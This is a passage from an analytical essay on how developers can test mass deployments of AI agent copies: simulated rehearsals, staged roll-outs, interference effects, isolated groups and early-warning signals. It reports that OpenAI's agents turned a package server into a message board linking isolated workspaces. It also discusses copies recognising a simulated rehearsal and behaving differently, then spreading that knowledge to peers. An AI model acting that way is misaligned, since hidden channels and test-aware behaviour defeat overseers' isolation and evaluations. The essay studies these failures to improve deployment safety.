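Smaller rehearsals are far more practical. On the deployment's own hardware, 10,000 copies could live through a simulated year in under four days. If the simulated world were accurate, this would be enough to reveal a failure whose critical population size is below 10,000. But in the naming game, this size varied greatly between models and questions, so a tester wouldn't know in advance whether 10,000 copies were enough. A smaller rehearsal also gives fewer chances to see a rare fault in single copies.

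Simulated users also cost money. UserLM-2.0 costs $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol playing the user. If each of a million copies had ten conversations a day, a year of conversations would cost about $4 million with UserLM-2.0 and $7.5 billion with GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulated users may therefore be easier to afford than the copies, because the tester can't replace the copies with something smaller without changing what is being tested.

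If the copies' experiences matter morally, the rehearsal has another drawback. A million copy-years in simulation contain as much experience as a million copy-years of deployment, however fast the hardware runs them. If deployment would make the copies miserable, an accurate rehearsal would too. The tester could stop at the first sign of trouble, so a rehearsal that fails early might involve relatively little suffering, but one in which none appears must run to the end.

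Replacing the copies with formulas or tables of measured probabilities largely avoids this moral problem, since such stand-ins presumably experience nothing, but it also leaves out whatever the formulas or tables don't describe. If a tester adds memory, personality and long conversations to make the stand-ins more faithful, the problem gradually returns. It could also arise with simulated users if they became detailed enough to react to a year of events as people would.

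### What testers have to know beforehand

Each method brings different failures within reach and relies on different knowledge:

| Method | Failures it can reveal | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring one agent | Cascades and tipping points that follow from simple choices | Every condition that affects the choice |
| Fitting a model to small groups | Drift and lasting disagreement in somewhat larger groups | Whether larger groups follow the same rule |
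| Replaying conversations | Faults that one realistic message can trigger | Whether future messages will resemble old ones |
| Simulating users | Faults that develop during a conversation | How people will react to the new system |
| Rehearsing with every copy | Rare faults, spreading behaviour and overloaded resources | How the outside world and its agents behave |

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to acquire this knowledge. Researchers specify what each agent can see, when it acts and what it remembers, then run the population and check whether a suspected failure appears. If it does, those conditions are sufficient to cause it, and the researchers can try changing them. If it doesn't, the deployed population may still have some condition that the experiment lacked. The last step is therefore to compare the simulation with data from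 real use, which don't exist before a new kind of template is first deployed.

Matching known data can also be misleading. EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households are language models, reproduces Okun's law, a relation between unemployment and economic output. Researchers had taken this as a sign of realism, but Itkin found that the relation follows from the simulation's accounting and appears however the households behave. A tester therefore can't use it to learn about the agents.

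Small errors matter more in a long rehearsal because each day starts from the previous day's result. Suppose the simulation adds one unit of error every day. If the system reduces its existing error by 10% a day, the total never exceeds 10 units. If it leaves existing error unchanged, the total reaches 100 units after 100 days. If it increases existing error by 5% a day, the total reaches about 2,600 units over the same period. Many of the failures that testers most want to predict involve this kind of growth, such as a behaviour that spreads or a habit that strengthens itself. Baumann and Starnini likewise found that errors in the measured response matter most near a tipping point.

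OpenAI's message board shows how a tester could miss a condition. Before May 2026, the designers of a rehearsal would probably have treated the package server only as a source of software, and might have replaced it with an imitation that couldn't store notes. Once OpenAI's staff had seen the board, they could have shown a lone agent a fake one full of peers planning an attack and asked what it would do next. That test would have taken minutes, but staff would have known to run it only because agents had already discovered that the server could store notes.

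A canary may also recognise the rehearsal and behave differently, and a larger rehearsal makes this harder to prevent. Suppose each copy has a one in 100,000 chance of noticing a flaw that proves its world is simulated. A lone canary would almost certainly miss the flaw, but in a rehearsal with a million copies, about ten would notice it. If the copies share a message board, one of those ten could tell all the others.

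## Enlarging the population in stages

A developer can begin a deployment with a few copies instead of rehearsing it, then pause at each larger number to check for trouble, which is called staged exposure. The copies are working in the real world, so there is no simulation for them to detect. Each stage adds more real users, peers and surroundings, including some that nobody would have thought to simulate. Google also recommends several stages for releasing software. The first is small and is used to check for obvious signs of trouble such as crashes, and larger stages add measures that are harder to interpret.

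### The price of each stage

If a developer multiplies the number of copies by a growth factor *g* at each step, then

number of stages = log(final size/first size)/log *g*,

rounded up. Growing from 100 copies to a billion is a ten-million-fold increase, which takes seven tenfold steps or 24 doublings. With 30 days of observation before each step, the tenfold plan takes 210 days and the doubling plan about two years.

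Enlarging the population in smaller steps limits the damage from a failure that appears only above a critical size. A developer who doubles the population at each step will overshoot that size by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten for tenfold steps.

They also limit rare faults in single copies. Suppose the current stage has *N* copies with *e* exposures each. The earlier stages had *N*/*g* copies, *N*/*g*² and so on, so the total exposure so far is about *Neg*/(*g* − 1). If no failure has occurred, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3(*g* − 1)/(*Neg*). The next stage will have *gNe* exposures, so the developer should expect at most 3(*g* − 1) failures in it, however large the population has become:

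| Growth factor | Stages | Total time with 30-day stages | Total time with 90-day stages | Upper limit on expected failures in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 2 years | 5.9 years | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 210 days | 1.7 years | 27 |
| 100 | 4 | 120 days | 1 year | 297 |

Each stage must last as long as the slowest outside response that matters, because adding copies can't shorten a fixed delay. If a fault occurs when there are 10,000 copies and its harm appears 90 days later, a population that grows tenfold every 30 days will have reached ten million copies by then.

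### Why a clean stage can mislead

In a small stage, a few people have copies and most don't, so the copies' effects on everyone else can be spread too thinly to notice. Suppose 1,000 fans want 100 concert tickets, so each has a 10% chance. A developer gives ten of them a copy that buys tickets instantly, and all ten succeed. The other 990 compete for the remaining 90 tickets, so their chance falls to 9.1%, which hardly anyone would notice. In this trial, a copy appears to raise a fan's chance from 9.1% to 100%. Once every fan has a copy, each fan's chance is 10% again.

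This is interference, which may also have distorted trials of AI in colonoscopy. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, looked for it in a French programme that gave unemployed young graduates intensive help finding work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets to offer the help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would be offered it.

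According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that evaluates social policies, people who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months than people in the same areas who had not. But the people who had not been offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have it than job seekers in areas without the programme. The real gain was therefore only about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An ordinary trial would have compared people only within the same areas and found a gain of 2.5 points.

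The 2.1-point loss is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level. Crépon and colleagues also couldn't show that the loss grew with the share of people offered help, as it should if displacement caused it, though they may have had too little data. The evidence is stronger in very competitive job markets, where the loss was 7.7 points.

Interference can exaggerate harm as well as benefit. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) compared higher and lower fees on Airbnb. When they assigned fees to individual listings, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.207 per listing, a figure scaled to conceal Airbnb's real numbers. But a guest put off by a more expensive listing could book a cheaper one nearby, which widened the gap between the two groups. They also assigned fees to whole clusters of similar listings,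 which reduces such switching. Comparing the two designs, they estimated that interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the apparent drop in bookings.

A partial roll-out can also miss a failure completely. Suppose each copy asks a shared human staff for help once every 100 hours, and the staff can answer 100 requests an hour. A stage with 1,000 copies sends ten requests an hour, which the staff can easily handle. A deployment of 100,000 copies sends 1,000 an hour, so the backlog grows by 900 an hour. After eight hours, 7,200 requests are waiting, enough to occupy the staff for 72 hours.

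The critical population size here is 10,000 copies, by the same calculation as for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. If requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer, a standard queueing formula gives the average time to an answer as 1/(100 − requests per hour) hours:

| Copies | Requests per hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 seconds |
| 2,000 | 20 | 45 seconds |
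| 4,000 | 40 | 1 minute |
| 8,000 | 80 | 3 minutes |
| 16,000 | 160 | Keeps growing |

A developer who doubles the population at each stage can stop when the waiting time triples between 4,000 and 8,000 copies, but one who goes straight from 1,000 to 10,000 gets no such warning. Comparing the new copies with an older system that uses the same staff wouldn't reveal the problem, because both wait in the same queue and would slow down together. Google warns that a faulty canary (a new version on limited trial) can harm its control (the old version it is compared with) in this way, and advises engineers to check absolute standards too.

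Shared data can even make the worse of two systems look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses pairs of recommendation algorithms that learn from the same results. One uses some of its recommendations to experiment, while the other always recommends whatever has done best so far. Alone, the second can get stuck on a poor choice, and its expected losses keep growing. In a partial trial, it learns from the first one's experiments without giving up any of its own recommendations to experiment, so it can appear to win. If the developer then gives it all the traffic, the experiments stop. Copies that rely on notes written by human colleagues might likewise do well in a small stage and fail after replacing those colleagues.

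### Comparing one stage with the next

Using several stages lets the developer detect interference. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn experiment in which the measured benefit shrank as more units received the new treatment. Competition would produce this effect, as in the ticket example. On social networks, the benefit often grows instead, because people respond to what their friends do. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) reports this growth in extensive experiments on a sharing platform.

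In one of the tests they propose, Han and colleagues examine units whose own treatment stayed the same between two stages. If these units' results changed with the number of treated units around them, there is interference. Li, Wang and Wang suggest a simpler check for cases where data is shared. If overall results get worse as the apparently better algorithm receives more traffic, the developer has probably chosen the wrong one.

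Developers can also use early stages to estimate the effect of full deployment. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) describes a way to do this without knowing who influences whom, by fitting a curve through the average outcomes at each stage and extending it to 100%. Suppose complaints run at 10 per 1,000 customers before the roll-out, 10.5 when 10% of customers have a copy, and 11 when 20% do. A straight line through these points gives 15 per 1,000 at full deployment.

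The method works if each person's outcome depends on interactions among only a few neighbours at a time. Cortez and colleagues note that this condition generally rules out thresholds and saturation. If the staff become overloaded once half the customers have a copy, complaints will follow the straight line up to that point and then rise sharply. The early stages would give the same forecast of 15 with or without the threshold.

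### Stages that cover a whole community

A developer can reach the final density of copies early by putting all the copies in a stage in one place. In the congestion example, the 1,000 copies could all go to one office with its own staff, who make up a hundredth of the total staff. They would receive ten requests an hour and could answer one, the same ratio as in the full deployment of 100,000 copies. The backlog would appear on the first day, with no more copies than in the stage where it did not appear.

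In early 2021, medical researchers tried this on the scale of a town by vaccinating almost all the adults of Serrana, in Brazil, against COVID-19. The magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that they divided the town into 25 areas and that 27,160 of the 45,644 residents received two doses within eight weeks. According to the Butantan Institute, which ran the study, once coverage reached 70% to 75%, cases fell even among people who hadn't completed their vaccination. It also reported protection among children, who had received no vaccine. A trial that vaccinated a few people in each of many towns could hardly have detected this, because the virus would have kept circulating among everyone else.

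Communities are never completely separate. Science News' *How a small city in Brazil may reveal how fast vaccines can curb COVID-19* quotes a researcher's estimate that about 15,000 of Serrana's residents commute long distances to work. They could catch the virus elsewhere and bring it home, which would make the vaccine look less effective than it would be in a fully vaccinated country. Copies in a test town would likewise deal with suppliers, customers and agents outside it.

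One community's results may also fail to predict another's. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of AI agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, the results became extreme and unpredictable, and the agents corrected themselves less well than people do. If a failure of this kind occurs in 30% of communities, a developer needs to test nine of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those nine may still differ from later communities. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) describes applying results from one population to another as an open problem when units affect each other.

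A whole-community stage matches the final density of copies but not their final number. A town with 10,000 copies can't show a failure that needs 100,000 of them to interact. It also can't show what happens when copies everywhere draw on the same world market, or when their writing fills the training data of later models.

### Keeping copies in separate groups

A developer can also keep the interacting population small. If it suspects that trouble starts at around 5,000 copies, it can deploy them in groups of 1,000, each with its own message board, servers and support staff. A billion copies would then form a million groups.

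Cloud providers already divide services like this. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* describes splitting a service into independent cells with a fixed maximum size, which reduces the risk of surprises when load and performance don't rise in proportion. Engineers can find a cell's limit by loading it until it fails, whereas regularly simulating every customer of a large service would cost too much. They can then expand the service by adding cells of a size they have already tested.

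AWS acknowledges that testing a cell doesn't test the whole system made up of cells. Groups of copies would still share the public internet, the markets they trade in and their template. A news event could make them all act at once, even if no group had contacted another. Keeping the groups separate also prevents whatever useful work a larger group could have done together.

The groups also have to stay separate, but OpenAI's agents turned a package server into a message board that connected hundreds of supposedly isolated workspaces. A small number of such links can connect most of the groups. If accidental links form between groups at random, a large connected population appears once each group has more than one link on average. At an average of two links, it includes about 80% of the groups. With 1,000 groups, an average of two requires links between only 0.2% of the possible pairs. A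 developer who relies on separation therefore has to keep looking for links after deployment.

The threshold of 5,000 is also only a suspicion. To check it, the developer would have to let larger groups interact somewhere, which is what separation was meant to avoid.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This is called critical slowing down. Suppose a fraction *a* of each day's disturbance remains the next day, and a new random shock with a variance of 1 arrives daily. The variance of the total disturbance is then 1/(1 − *a*²), and its autocorrelation, the correlation between one day and the next, is *a*:

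| Fraction remaining the next day (*a*) | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 day | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 days | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 days | 50 |

A developer could look for rising variance and autocorrelation from stage to stage, or send a burst of extra requests and time the recovery. The most dangerous case takes the longest to measure. At *a* = 0.99, the disturbance would not halve within a 30-day stage.

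Communities of AI agents have tipping points. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated communities of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to work in factories and share resources to survive. The community's survival changed abruptly once the researchers had instructed about 25% of the agents to disregard benevolence. They also estimated that a thriving community could normally lose 19 agents before it was likely to collapse, but only 5.4 when every agent disregarded benevolence. A shrinking margin would be an excellent warning, but the researchers estimated it from many simulated runs, including ones that collapsed, and a developer with a single live population has no such record.

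Honey bee colonies are a more realistic test of the warning signs. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied temperature records from ten colonies. Five had a mite infestation and collapsed, and five survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, but they also rose in healthy ones. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, variance scored 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38, respectively. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten colonies are too few for any of these scores to be precise.

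In their simulations, the signs became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, which is more than twice as long as the whole 30-day doubling plan. A server log records far more data per day than a thermometer in a hive, so a developer might need less time. But Proverbio and colleagues point out that theory predicts these signs only when conditions change slowly, and a tenfold step can take a population from well below its tipping point to well above it in one day.

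*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that early warning signals can appear when no tipping point is near. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds cases where one system drives another and only the first gives any warning. Developers should therefore monitor the staff and servers that copies depend on, as well as the copies themselves.

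Even a fairly good indicator would raise many false alarms. Suppose one of the 24 stages in a doubling plan is dangerous, and an indicator detects danger 80% of the time but also goes off in 20% of safe stages. The developer should expect between four and five false alarms, and each alarm has only a 15% chance of being real. That may justify a longer look at a stage, but a company that has already investigated four false alarms may ignore the fifth. If the indicator doesn't go off, that is weak evidence that the stage is safe.

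### Competition and long pauses

A company with competitors may be unwilling to spend 210 days on a roll-out, let alone two years. If new versions came every ten weeks, as OpenAI's GPT-4o updates did, a developer that increased its number of copies tenfold every 30 days would have only 10,000 at work when the next version was ready. A rival that skipped the pauses could take most of the customers, and the developer's caution would then protect few people.

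However, the developer can catch most failures without a long pause at every size. An overloaded queue can appear at any stage, but it shows up within days. Doctors may take months to lose a skill, but the loss doesn't depend on how many copies are working elsewhere. The developer could watch for it during a single 90-day pause at 10,000 copies and spend three days at each of the other six stages. This would take 108 days, compared with 630 if every stage lasted 90 days. Long pauses at large sizes are necessary only for failures that take a long time to appear and occur only in a large population. For example, a market might adjust to the copies' purchases only if there were millions of copies, and the adjustment might take months.

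Dividing the population into separate groups could save more time. If groups of 1,000 can't affect one another, the developer can test one thoroughly and then add others quickly, while watching for links between groups and for strain on anything they share.

This reply works for failures that a developer already understands, but not for a slow failure that nobody has thought of, since the developer won't know to wait for it. A company in a hurry also has a reason to decide that none of its possible failures are slow. That would be harder if it had to publish the length of each pause, and the reason for it, before the roll-out began.
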